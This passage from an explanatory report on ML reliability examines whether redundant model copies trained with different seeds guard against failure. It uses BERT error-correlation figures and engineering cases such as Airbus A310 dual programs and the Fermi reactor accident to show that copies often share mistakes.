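Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

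Developers can also reduce the coupling between a model and the software around it. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to the model's output, so that nobody can use it without the developers' knowledge, and keeping a frozen version for other programs until their owners have checked the new one. The frozen version may go out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions.

### Several seeds as backups

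Another option is to run several copies trained with different seeds and compare their answers. How much this helps depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes. Let εᵢ be the chance that a newly trained copy gets case i wrong. Two copies with unrelated seeds both get it wrong with probability εᵢ², so over many cases

share that both get wrong = (average error)² + variance of εᵢ across cases.

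If every case is equally hard, the variance is zero and the second copy is as useful as an independent backup. If all copies fail on exactly the same cases, the second copy is useless. Knight and Leveson suspected this pattern in their programs too, with some parts of the problem hard for everyone.

The 100 copies of BERT mostly made the same mistakes, even on ordinary sentence pairs. They averaged about 16% error, and two copies disagreed on 6.9% of pairs. Even if one copy was right in every disagreement, both must have been wrong on at least 12.5% of pairs, whereas independent errors would have coincided on only 2.6%. A second copy would therefore have been right on at most a little over a fifth of the first one's mistakes.

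Shifted data can make this worse. On the false inferences from passive sentences, the copies averaged 1% accuracy, so two random copies would both be wrong at least 98% of the time. On sentences with subject and object swapped, accuracy varied widely between copies but averaged only 19%. By the formula, two random copies would both be wrong on at least 0.81² ≈ 66% of those sentences.

These sentences are deliberately difficult, and all 100 copies shared one pretrained checkpoint. Copies from separate pretraining runs may share fewer mistakes, as the reward models did. Most of the retraining studies report how much copies' scores vary or how often their answers differ, which isn't enough to calculate how often they fail together on shifted data.

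Disagreement between programs or models can still be a useful warning. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that ran two programs and could disconnect if their outputs differed too much, because the crew had backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed far more often on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones, so a rise in disagreement could warn a developer that the inputs have changed. But a clinic can't stop work whenever two models disagree, and its specialist may not have time to review every disagreement. Comparing outputs also fails to detect errors when both copies make the same mistake.

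Extra safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues describe how, in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in Michigan's Fermi reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The risk from a second model is less dramatic, but it adds another part to maintain and another set of outputs for other programs to depend on.

Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for causes that could make all the backups fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups differ. For a self-driving car, the National Academies suggest adding radar and laser sensors that can work when camera-based recognition fails. A new random seed changes neither the camera nor the training photographs, so it leaves two of the most likely causes of shared failure in place.
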